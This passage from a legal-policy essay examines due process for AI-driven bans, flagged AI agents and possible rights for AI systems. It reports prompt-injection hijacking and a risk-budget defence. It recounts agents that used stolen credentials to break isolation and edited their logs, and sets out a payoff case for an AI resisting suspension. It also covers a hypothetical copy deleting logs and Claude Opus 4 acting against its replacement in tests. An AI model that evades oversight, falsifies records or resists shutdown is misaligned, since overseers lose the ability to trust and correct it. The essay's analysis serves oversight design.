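The other problem is that the company supplies most of the numbers. In *Mathews*, the two sides gave the U.S. Supreme Court very different estimates of what more hearings would cost. The Court didn't decide between them, and said only that the cost "would not be insubstantial". It also gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgement of the programme's officials that their procedures were fair. Those officials were doing a job Congress had given them. An AI company has less claim to that trust, because it saves money by concluding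 that reviews are too expensive.

Even an honest company has an incentive to review too few bans, because it pays for the reviews while its users bear most of the losses from wrongful bans. Suppose the company loses $60 of profit for each customer it wrongly bans. In the example, reviewing every ban would cost it $150,000 and bring back 400 customers, who are worth $24,000 to it. It would choose not to review them all, even though its users would gain $200,000. To make the decision less one-sided, a regulator could require the company to publish its estimates, and an outsider could survey banned users about what they lost. The company should also have to use the same estimate of danger when it accepts new customers as when it rejects appeals.

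The numbers also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that welfare recipients may now need different procedures, because agencies cut off benefits with automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and funding for legal help has fallen. For AI companies, technology may make better procedures affordable. If software cut the cost of a review from $15 to $1 without reducing accuracy, reviewing every ban would be worthwhile as long as each reinstated offender did less than $2,000 of harm, compared with $526 when a review costs $15.

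### Appeals or audits?

A company that bans millions of accounts might do better to spend its money finding out why its system makes mistakes. Scholars have debated this choice for years in content moderation, the process by which social media companies decide what users may post. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, says lawmakers should pay more attention to decisions made "upstream of any individual case". For an AI company, these would include the choice of threshold and training data. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argued that rules for so many posts can't be enforced without some probability of error. On this view, the company should openly choose which errors it prefers, because it can't correct them all afterwards.

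Mashaw, who criticized the three factors, also argued in the 1970s that benefits agencies should use quality control to make claims decisions more accurate. Citron takes a middle position and would replace some of the traditional hearing with quality control where automation has made the hearing ineffective. Caputo would also set rules for when a change to an agency's AI model is big enough to require a new process. Such rules would be useful for AI companies, because a classifier retrained after passing an audit may make different mistakes.

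The blog post *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) criticizes regulators for wanting platforms to find and remove harmful material automatically and in bulk, but expecting them to deal with wrongful removals through individual complaints. A company that can ban 10,000 people in an afternoon should also be able to check for mistakes on that scale.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees with Douek that individual appeals often come "too late" and offer "too little". But Klonick sees no need to choose between individual review and systemic oversight, since individual decisions are part of the system, and worries that treating the two as alternatives will undo protections that scholars and advocates fought hard to win for users. Douek objects that appeals let companies appear accountable without changing anything. Klonick doubts that Douek's own proposals, which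 include annual plans, compliance reports, quality checks and government audits, would avoid this problem.

Audits could help the company restore more innocent users in the example of 10,000 bans. Suppose 300 of the 500 wrong bans came from one faulty rule, which treated a common security tool as malware and caused 600 bans in total. The company audits a random 1,000 of its bans for $15,000. About 60 of them will involve the tool, and the reviewers should notice that many of those are wrong. The company can then fix the rule and review the other 540 bans it caused for another $8,100. If reviewers still catch 80% of the mistakes they see, the company restores about 256 innocent users, compared with 160 when it waits for appeals. Fixing the rule also protects future users.

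The audit still leaves about 244 innocent people banned. Most of their bans had different causes, and few were in the sample. Publishing the finding that 5% of bans are wrong would help none of them. If the company fixed the rule without reopening old cases, even the users of the security tool would stay banned. This is why Kaminski and Urban wanted people to have a right to contest AI decisions even where audits exist.

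Appeals can correct mistakes that depend on facts outside the company's records, such as a tester's contract with a hospital. They do little for people who don't know they can appeal, or who lose too little each time to bother. In Michigan, appeals could have corrected at most 7% of the fraud findings. Reviewers who each see only one case may never notice that they are all reversing the same mistake.

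Audits are therefore the better tool for refused requests and fallbacks, where a single mistake is too small to justify a review but a faulty rule may affect thousands of people. Permanent bans need both audits and appeals, which work best when each informs the other. Abiri recommends remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules". A company could do this by having reviewers record why each overturned ban was wrong. If several successful appeals involve the same security tool, the company should find everyone else it banned over that tool and reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask.

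## Who should be heard when the flagged user is an AI agent?

A company that reopens a case has to hear from somebody, which is harder to arrange when software took the flagged action. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, often under a user's account, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Today's agents have no legal rights, so nobody owes the agent itself a hearing. (The next section covers whether that could change.) But blocking an agent can still hurt people.

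For example, a clinic manager might tell an agent to restock gloves and syringes. The agent fills a basket on a medical supplier's website, but the supplier's software flags the visitor as suspicious and stops the order. The clinic may run out of syringes. The agent's developer may lose a customer, or many customers if the supplier blocks every copy of the agent. The supplier loses a sale, though a fraudulent order would have cost it more. Patients whose vaccinations the clinic postpones have no account with any of these companies and may never learn what happened.

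In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human principal, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions. Their standard suggests hearing first from the principal, here the clinic's manager, who knows what the agent was supposed to buy.

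### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

The leading American case on keeping agents out of a website concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

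Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", text that identifies a browser to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's Assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon also objected to Comet sending sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

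Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction against the Assistant. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that a platform may shut out another company even if users willingly gave that company their passwords.

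On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction against Perplexity. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The digital rights group EFF had urged this reading. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the case returns to the district court.

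Amazon can still forbid agents, try to detect them, and perhaps sue for breach of contract. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they were deciding only what "access" means in the federal anti-hacking law. In comments on the article, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote preserving Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray warns that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a site directly from its developer's servers.

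The ruling makes the principal's position more important and riskier. If the user is the one accessing the site, the site can hold the user to its terms and close the account. Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring claims against users. Amazon's customers weren't parties to the case, but the judges considered them and said the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

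### How software scores an agent

A site can easily recognise an agent that identifies itself. Otherwise, it has to guess from behaviour, such as clicks that come faster than a person could make them. Such guesses also flag people, as when Google's fraud system mistook Dunnagan for a bot. An agent like Comet's is especially hard to separate from its user because both use the same internet address and login, so blocking the address or the login also locks out the person.

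The site also seldom knows what the principal asked for. The agent's own software has that information, but Surapani and colleagues point out that controls close to the AI model, which have more information about the task, are easier to bypass than controls close to the site's data, which often show only whose credentials the agent is using.

Surapani and colleagues suggest scoring each tool call, which is a single request from an agent to outside software, such as placing an order. The score would reflect:

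- the action, since deleting a file is riskier than reading one;
- the thing it affects, such as a bank account;
- whether untrusted text may have influenced the agent;
- how completely the agent's authority traces back to a person;
- whether the agent is behaving unusually.

A high score could require a human to approve the call. Some actions, such as sending personal data outside the organisation without approval, would stay forbidden whatever the score.

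In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Perplexity, tested a system that gives each task a risk budget. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent that reads it. Before a task begins, a language model picks out any limits in the user's request, such as "at most $200 per transfer", and matches the task to a category of similar ones. Each category permits only certain tools and limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the agent processes. The researchers set each of these limits so that 95% of earlier harmless runs stayed within it.

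A separate program then checks every call before it takes effect. If a call breaks one of the user's limits or uses an unlisted tool, the program blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would exceed a behavioural limit, the program only holds it while the agent reconsiders, then raises the limit by half. With a limit of 20 calls, the agent would pause at the 21st, 31st and 46th calls. Running totals catch attacks that checks on single calls miss. For example, a hijacked agent with permission to restart a service could keep it offline by restarting it repeatedly.

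The researchers set each behavioural limit so that about 5% of harmless runs will exceed it. With three limits, about 5% to 15% of harmless tasks will be interrupted at least once, assuming that new tasks resemble old ones. That seems acceptable as long as the agent only has to reconsider and nobody counts the interruptions towards a ban. On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the share of tasks that agents completed. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Surapani and colleagues want tests of such controls to report wrongful denials and the burden of approvals as well as the attacks stopped.

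### The clinic's order, step by step

Suppose the clinic's manager told the agent to spend up to $900 on 40 boxes of gloves and 2,000 syringes. The agent orders the gloves, then tries to send the syringes to an address the clinic has never used. The supplier's software detects ten times the usual number of syringes, a new address and very fast clicking, and the risk score crosses its threshold. The clinic may have opened a vaccination site, or the agent may have read a web page with a thief's address in hidden text while comparing prices. In the second case, the flag is right even though the clinic is honest, and blocking the order protects the clinic.

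The supplier can limit the block to one action by holding the syringes, shipping the gloves and leaving the account open. This would not be enough if the password appeared to have been stolen, because every order from the account would then be suspect.

The agent needs a notice that specifies what it should stop doing. The manager needs a separate notice, sent by text message or another channel the agent can't use, because a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own order. The developer needs a notice too if several customers' agents make the same odd request, since that would suggest a flaw in the product.

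Surapani and colleagues warn against prompts that read only "Allow this action?" They propose showing the person the exact action, what influenced it and what the person had delegated, with options to approve it once, change it or refuse. Here the message could be "Your agent wants to send 2,000 syringes to 14 Mill Road, an address you have never used." The manager can answer in seconds, whereas a human user accused of bad intentions may have no quick way to disprove the accusation. But the supplier should save these messages for important decisions, because people who get too many start approving them without reading.

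The manager can say whether the clinic approved the order, but a fraudster posing as a clinic would also say yes. A supplier that suspects the clinic itself should therefore ask for something like a registration with a health regulator. The developer can provide a record of the instruction and the pages the agent read. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because whatever misled the agent may also have shaped the explanation.

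Adapting the list of records that Surapani and colleagues recommend, the log of this order should include:

- the manager's instruction and spending limit;
- the order the agent tried to place;
- the pages and messages it had read by then;
- any other agents involved, and what each had authority to do;
- the rule or score that stopped the order;
- who later approved or refused it, and when.

The developer has the instruction and the supplier has the score, so neither could assemble the whole log alone. Surapani and colleagues describe matching such records across organisations as an open problem. A shared reference number for each blocked order would be a simple start. A digital signature in the log can prove that someone with the clinic's key approved the task, but not that the manager meant the syringes to go to Mill Road. A complete log could also contain patients' details, which the clinic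 should remove before sharing it.

### What does the flag attach to?

To do more than hold one order, the supplier has to decide what it is blocking. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a fictional example to show how confusing this can get. Someone lets Claude speed up their home internet, and Claude makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs contain the name of a version of Claude that nobody claims, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

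Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from one another according to their goals. They think the law will need thick identity so that it can penalise agents directly when no human could have prevented the harm. They compare agents to twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If the twins share a goal, punishing only one of them won't deter either twin.

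The clinic's supplier mostly needs thin identity, because it has to know whom to notify. The twins also show that blocking a single session, or one run of an agent, often achieves little, because anyone can start another copy with the same instructions in seconds. An account is harder to replace, but blocking it also stops the clinic's staff from ordering by hand.

| What the supplier blocks | When that makes sense | Who else loses access | Who should be heard |
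|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The rest of the task looks normal | Nobody | The principal |
| One session | A malicious page may have hijacked the agent | Nobody | The principal |
| One account | Someone stole the password, or the customer is dishonest | Everyone who orders through the account | The account holder |
| Every agent from one developer | The product has a flaw | All the developer's customers at that site | The developer |
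| Every agent that uses one model | The model itself has a flaw | Customers of many developers | The model's maker and those developers |

Suppose 100,000 of the supplier's customers use agents that run on the same model, and 50 of these customers are fraudsters. Blocking the model would stop the 50 but also shut out the agents of 99,950 honest customers. If the problem is instead a flaw in the model that has let hidden text hijack the agents on 50 accounts, blocking only those accounts would leave the others open to the same attack. A short block on the whole model may then be justified while its maker fixes the flaw.

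The supplier can choose the right unit only if it can tell agents apart. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an ID that other parties could use to look up information about it. Surapani and colleagues propose that the record name the agent's operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the limits of its authority and when that authority expires. Some newer designs use signed tokens that one agent passes to the next, and each agent can narrow the authority it received but not widen it. These designs are at an early stage and work least well between organisations, where the clinic and its supplier need them. OpenAI already has a simpler version, optional customer identifiers that let it suspend one customer instead of a developer's whole organisation.

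Arbel and colleagues propose a bigger change, the "A-corp", a company that AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, sue and be sued, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Owners would have to disclose who they are, and changes of ownership would go on a public record (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, 2026). This could help when nobody can find the human behind an agent, but it adds little for the clinic, which already has a legal name and a bank account.

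### Should sites have to hear from agents' users at all?

One objection is that agents act too fast and too often for hearings. Du and colleagues note that traditional access controls assume people act at a limited rate and fear the consequences of misbehaving, neither of which is true of agents. Suppose the supplier receives 50,000 orders a day from agents and its software holds 1% of them. Reviewing the 500 held orders at ten minutes each would take about ten full-time staff.

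Site owners can also argue that they have a right to exclude agents by default, much as a shop can refuse to serve delivery robots. Goldman takes this argument seriously because Amazon made its wishes clear and operators need the power to keep out attackers. But he also expects operators to claim more power than they need, and worries that ordinary people could face legal trouble for visiting sites without checking the terms.

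A site that bans all agents isn't accusing any customer, so it doesn't owe each customer a hearing. It should publish the rule in a form that software can read and let people order by hand. But a supplier that accepts agents and then rejects the clinic's agent as fraudulent has made an accusation, and it should give a reason. A blanket ban gives developers a reason to disguise their agents. Developers would have more reason to label their agents if sites clearly explained why a labelled agent was stopped and gave it a quick way to resume.

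Automatic retry after verification would solve much of the problem of speed. It could work like this:

1. The supplier's site sends the agent a code that identifies the held order, the fact in doubt and a way to confirm it.
2. The agent stops, and the manager gets the question through a separate channel.
3. If the manager confirms the order, the clinic's system issues an approval that is valid once and only for that order.
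4. The agent tries again with the approval, and the supplier releases the order and clears the flag.

If this resolved 90% of the 500 held orders, one person could review the rest.

Existing systems give flagged agents some explanation. RATION reports which rule an agent broke, but it runs on the agent's side, not the supplier's. OpenAI's API returns the code "cyber_policy", which at least identifies the subject. But for organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the API returns the same code whether OpenAI has rejected one request or suspended access. Their agents can't tell from the code alone whether to change the request or stop entirely.

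Clear reasons could also help a hijacked agent, which might try hundreds of variations until one got through. The supplier should therefore allow only a few retries and require an approval that the agent can't produce itself. For agents that do sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous actions for human approval and to block them if no reviewer is available. The same default suits the syringe order, but it could leave the clinic without syringes if the manager is asleep. The supplier should offer a phone number for urgent orders and let another member of the clinic's staff confirm the address.

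## Could an AI system be owed due process in its own right?

When the supplier held the clinic's order, the manager could explain it, and the agent's only task was to stop and wait. American law gives the agent itself no protection. The Constitution guarantees due process only to a "person", and the law treats an AI system as somebody's property. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, the company could demand a hearing, because it would lose something valuable, but the model couldn't.

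But courts have treated corporations as "persons" under the due process clauses since the nineteenth century, so a company can contest a fine even though nobody thinks it has feelings.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what American law would require if a future AI system were a person in the fuller sense that humans are. They don't claim that any current system qualifies, and they don't recommend building one that would. They accept that banning such systems may be plan A and call their own proposal plan B.

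### Suspension and deletion

Alexander and Simon start from the difference between corporate and natural persons. A state creates a corporation by registering it and can later dissolve it, so the state already has an off-switch for any company that an AI runs. A natural person, such as a human, has rights that the state recognises but can't cancel at will. The off-switch becomes a legal problem only if an AI system is a natural person.

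To qualify, a system might have to reason, act autonomously, keep one identity over time, and be sentient or conscious. Alexander and Simon would also look for a robust inclination to act morally and an ability to keep promises. They leave the final list to lawmakers.

Under the moral requirement, a system that nobody could align with human values probably wouldn't count as a person, so officials could switch it off without a hearing. A government that wanted to act quickly could therefore avoid due process by declaring a system unalignable. Humans remain persons even when they become dangerous. To give AI persons similar security, the law would have to settle a system's status before anyone flags it.

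A system that did qualify would have a right to "continuity of existence", the counterpart of a human's right to life. This right would protect it from permanent deletion but not from a pause. Engineers can suspend a system, save its weights and its state, including its memories and whatever it was doing, and later restart it where it stopped. Alexander and Simon compare such a pause to dreamless sleep. They argue that it restricts the system's liberty, which governments may limit with due process, without ending its existence.

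Unlike a suspended AI system, a prisoner lives through every day of the sentence and never gets it back, so a mistaken suspension would usually do less harm than a mistaken imprisonment. Courts that weigh one right against another look for the least restrictive measure that will work. If suspending a system protects people as well as deleting it would, the government has no good reason to delete it.

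Alexander and Simon go too far when they say that a suspended system loses no future opportunities. This is roughly true if the suspension lasts a weekend, but after ten years the people the system worked with may have died and other systems will have taken over its work. Alexander and Simon do accept that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. Suspension also leaves some danger that deletion would remove, since a thief could steal the saved weights or a careless official could restart the system too soon.

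### From the flag to the review board

Alexander and Simon base their procedure on quarantine and on civil commitment, in which a state confines someone whose mental illness makes them dangerous. It would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted AI that isn't itself a person monitors the AI persons, who also promise to report any dangerous tendencies they detect in themselves.
2. If a system meets the published risk indicators, the monitor suspends it immediately.
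3. A board of humans and AI persons decides whether to restore the system or keep it inactive.
4. An agent whom the system chose in advance speaks for it. If it chose nobody, the board appoints someone.
5. If the system stays inactive, the board reviews the case at regular intervals, and the government may have to justify each extension by showing that no new alignment technique would solve the problem without harming the system's autonomy.

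The board could also order retraining as a kind of treatment. Alexander and Simon want courts to examine this very closely, because changing a person's values can amount to brainwashing.

A system that had already done serious harm would get a trial after its suspension. The burden of proof would be higher, because the punishment could include permanent alteration or deletion. Deletion would have to meet the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries ban altogether.

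There is precedent for acting first and holding the hearing afterwards. New York could suspend Barchi, a racehorse trainer, based on his horse's urine test, as long as a prompt hearing followed. The argument for acting quickly is stronger for AI systems, since a dangerous one could do far more damage in a week than a racehorse trainer could.

The periodic review is more likely to fail. Florida kept Kenneth Donaldson in a mental hospital for nearly 15 years despite his repeated requests for release. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a state can't simply confine a harmless person who is able to live safely outside. A suspended system can't complain as Donaldson did, and any official who restarts it will get the blame if something goes wrong. Automatic restoration after a missed review deadline might suit a banned spammer, but it would be reckless for a suspended system. A court could instead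 take over the review and make the agency pay for it.

The promise to self-report also conflicts with the legal history that Alexander and Simon recount. In 1638, English officials punished John Lilburne for refusing to swear to answer questions before he knew the charges, and the outrage helped establish the right to silence. Under this scheme, AI persons would have no such right and might be punished for not reporting themselves. A duty to report is easier to defend when it leads only to a short quarantine, as with an infectious disease. If prosecutors could use the report at a trial that might end in deletion, the system would have a strong reason not to report itself.

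### Predicting which systems are dangerous

Alexander and Simon say that using probabilities to identify dangerous AI persons may be the most controversial part of their proposal. They reply that American law already has precedents, including no-fly lists, COMPAS, and a Chicago police tool that estimated people's risk of involvement in violence. They also cite laws that let states keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences because of what they might do next. The Supreme Court upheld this practice in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997).

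These precedents show that American law sometimes allows such predictions, but not that the predictions are reliable or that the procedures are fair. Wisconsin lets judges consider COMPAS only alongside independent reasons, and a federal judge ruled the original complaints procedure for the No-Fly List unconstitutional. Alexander and Simon would allow a suspension based on the risk indicators alone.

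Suppose there are 10,000 AI persons, ten of them dangerous. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it suspends about 109 systems, roughly 100 of them harmless. Each suspended system then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. That might justify a day's pause that the system doesn't feel, but it is far too low to justify an indefinite one. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, or roughly 75% certainty, before a state commits a human to a mental hospital. To reach that level, the board would need new evidence about each system, because the harmless and dangerous systems that were flagged would have the same monitor score.

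### The case against AI rights

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called demands for AI rights a huge mistake and says humans should be ready to shut AI systems down. With Eric Elmoznino, he argued in *Science* in 2025 that researchers don't know how to build systems that will share human values. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* replies that withholding rights is risky too. A misaligned system might cooperate less if it had no protection, and if some systems were conscious, people could seriously mistreat them.

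Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, makes the fullest argument about control in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He writes that controlling something more capable than all of humanity is already an immense challenge, and that controlling something that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to score well on a benchmark. They used stolen credentials to break out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them.

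Suleyman also thinks Anthropic has created its own evidence. The company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses that uncertainty. As he says, that proves nothing about what Claude is. So a review board couldn't rely on a system's own account of its feelings, at least if its developer had trained it to give that account.

*Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Suleyman would change his mind about AI rights if evidence of consciousness emerged, though he thinks building a conscious AI would be reckless. In an earlier essay, *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Suleyman warned that people would campaign for AI rights even if the systems only seemed conscious, because nobody could easily prove that the systems weren't conscious.

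Alexander and Simon quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who said at Davos in January 2026 that it would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done" to build superintelligence after giving robots rights. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, also speaking at Davos that month, compared AI systems to millions of immigrants who would take jobs, change cultures and perhaps be loyal to foreign companies or governments. He asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons.

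The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to robot personhood in a 2010 essay with the deliberately harsh title *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that people should answer for what robots do because people design them, own them and choose their goals. In her view, treating a robot as a person dehumanises real people and encourages bad decisions about who is responsible. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also worry that companies will use AI systems to avoid liability. They want every AI system to be under human control and its decisions to be readable in court. They doubt that current systems are conscious, and argue that even a conscious one would lack the unified, lasting experience that makes someone a person.

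Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, go further and argue that machines aren't the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them. (Pasquale is the same scholar who thinks humans should be unable to sign away their due process rights in disputes with a government.)

Alexander and Simon respond well to the claim that rights would forbid an off-switch by pointing out that governments quarantine humans, who have rights. Their proposed monitor is even modelled on Scientist AI, a design from Bengio's organisation, LawZero, for a capable system with few goals of its own. But a right can slow officials down without forbidding them to act. If a judge could order a system's release before the board had met, one bad ruling might cause a disaster, so the law would have to keep the system off until the board had finished.

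The incident with the 1,200 agents raises a problem that the proposal doesn't resolve. If agents can coordinate in secret and falsify their logs, the board can't safely rely on records that a suspended system was able to edit. It also can't assume that its own AI members are independent of that system. Those members should at least run on different weights and have had no contact with the suspended system.

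Bryson's objection is easier to accommodate. A hearing for the AI system needn't excuse its developer, just as an employee's trial doesn't excuse an employer who ignored the danger. The law could require the developer to pay for the harm whatever the board decided.

### Rights for the sake of human safety

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a case for AI rights that doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that without these rights, humans and powerful AI systems with different goals may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

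Invented numbers show the structure. Each cell gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI coexists | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans coexist | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI coexists, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by coexisting. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by coexisting. The AI's payoffs are the same, so both attack and each gets 1. Enforceable contracts that let the two sides trade would add 4 to each side's payoff from peace. Coexisting with a peaceful partner would then bring 7, more than the 5 from attacking. Attacking would still be the best reply to an attack, though, so trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace but no reason to trust each other. Trade also matters less to an AI that can make everything it needs.

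These limited rights could give an AI system some due process. A system that owned money could ask for a hearing before the government took the money, as a corporation can now, but the system wouldn't gain a right to stay switched on.

Alexander and Simon think that economic rights may be too weak when a system's survival is at stake. They argue that a system would be more willing to accept suspension if the law guaranteed that it would be reversible and subject to review. A simplified version of the comparison treats survival as the system's only goal. Let r be the chance that a suspended system is eventually restored, d the cost of the delay as a fraction of what survival is worth to it, and s the chance that it could resist successfully. If failed resistance leads to deletion, the system does better by accepting suspension when

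r − d > s.

If a suspended system has a 95% chance of being restored and loses 2% from the delay, accepting suspension is better unless resistance would succeed more than 93% of the time. If only 10% of suspended systems were restored, accepting would be better only when resistance had less than an 8% chance of success. A credible review could therefore make a big difference to a system of moderate ability. It would make the least difference to a system that was nearly sure to win, the kind that Bengio and Tegmark fear most.

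*Against Coercion* (2026) also argues from safety but proposes much stronger rights. AI systems would own their weights and the computers they need, and nobody could take either away. On the paper's account, they would stay loyal because the arrangement would also protect them from one another. But switching off a system's computer would then violate its inalienable right to that computer, which would create the obstacle that Alexander and Simon try to avoid.

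### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several states have ruled out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states, and the fourth appears to be Tennessee, whose bill The Regulatory Review listed as pending in June. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's also denies it to the weather.

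Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI shouldn't have "any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law under which AI couldn't be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

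The Kentucky proposal addresses a problem that could arise now, when a company blames its software for a crime. Ohio's declaration is harder to defend, because a vote can't determine whether a machine has feelings. A later legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that they close the question of personhood permanently. But a legislature that has declared a scientific question settled may be slow to look at new evidence.

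These laws have a limited effect on due process. A state can't change what "person" means in the federal Constitution, so Congress or the federal courts could still take a different view. The laws also don't appear to stop a company from reviewing its own decision to shut down a model. Some states may move in the other direction. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely, which they think would give the agent a corporation's rights in practice.

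### A thousand copies

If AI systems ever got hearings, the three disputes from sentencing would look different. The moral objection to group-based prediction is that people shouldn't suffer for what others like them have done. It loses much of its force when the others are copies, because copies share much of whatever produces their behaviour, unlike defendants who merely live in the same postcode. If one of a thousand copies with the same weights sabotages a safety test, the rest might well do the same in the same situation.

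Copies of an AI system may not share everything that shapes their behavior. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has spent a year working for a different company, and one deletes a log to hide a mistake. Investigators restart that copy from its saved state and run the same situation 200 times, and it deletes the log in 90 of the runs. They then remove its memories of the job and repeat the test, and it never deletes the log. The memories evidently made the difference, so this evidence doesn't justify suspending the other 999 copies, which don't have those memories.

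It doesn't prove they are safe either. A system that deletes the log in 0.5% of runs could easily go 200 runs without doing it, and at that rate about five of the thousand copies would delete it. The other copies also have their own memories, so investigators should test a sample of them too. If the suspected harm was a deleted log, the copies could keep working in the meantime. If it was an attack on a power grid, a short suspension of all thousand would be reasonable.

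Investigators can restart the same AI system in a given situation as often as they like, so they can estimate its own risk there instead of using the rate for similar systems. No court can test a human defendant this way. As Imrey and Dawid pointed out, reoffending data can't reveal one person's own risk, because nobody can release the same prisoner again and again. Repeated testing of an AI system could therefore satisfy the demand for individualisation better than a human trial does.

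The tests would also make a flag easier to contest. The system's agent could ask for a rerun with one disputed fact changed. Stewart wants the same option for people rejected by an algorithm. But the rerun has to reproduce the messages and websites that the system originally saw, and a system that detects a test may behave better than usual. Investigators could look inside the network for signs that it detected the test, though Alexander and Simon note that the science of interpreting networks is still at an early stage. Unlike a human defendant, who can stay silent, an AI system couldn't stop investigators from reading its memory. Alexander and Simon also suggest that AI persons might have a right to privacy, which courts would have to weigh against such inspections.

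It isn't clear who would get the hearing. Alexander and Simon describe a language model as one set of weights that runs as billions of brief, overlapping instances, and they don't think these instances have the lasting identity needed to be a person. A robot with its own memory that couldn't be backed up would be easier to single out. It would also be harder to suspend safely, because there would be no other copy if its hardware failed in storage.

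Giving each of a million copies of an AI system its own ten-minute hearing would take about 167,000 hours. A board could instead hold one hearing about the weights they share and let a representative for any copy argue that that copy's memories or task make it different. Courts do something similar in class actions, where they decide the common questions together and leave individual ones for later.

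### What Anthropic has promised

In practice, the closest thing to due process for AI systems is a set of promises about old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also interview the model and record any preferences it expresses about future models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

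Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping its models' weights, including safety and the models' possible welfare, which it calls the most speculative reason. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly favored ethical ways of arguing against its replacement, but it took misaligned actions when the test left it no other option. If the prospect of being stored rather than destroyed makes a model behave better, keeping its weights could be worthwhile even if it feels nothing.

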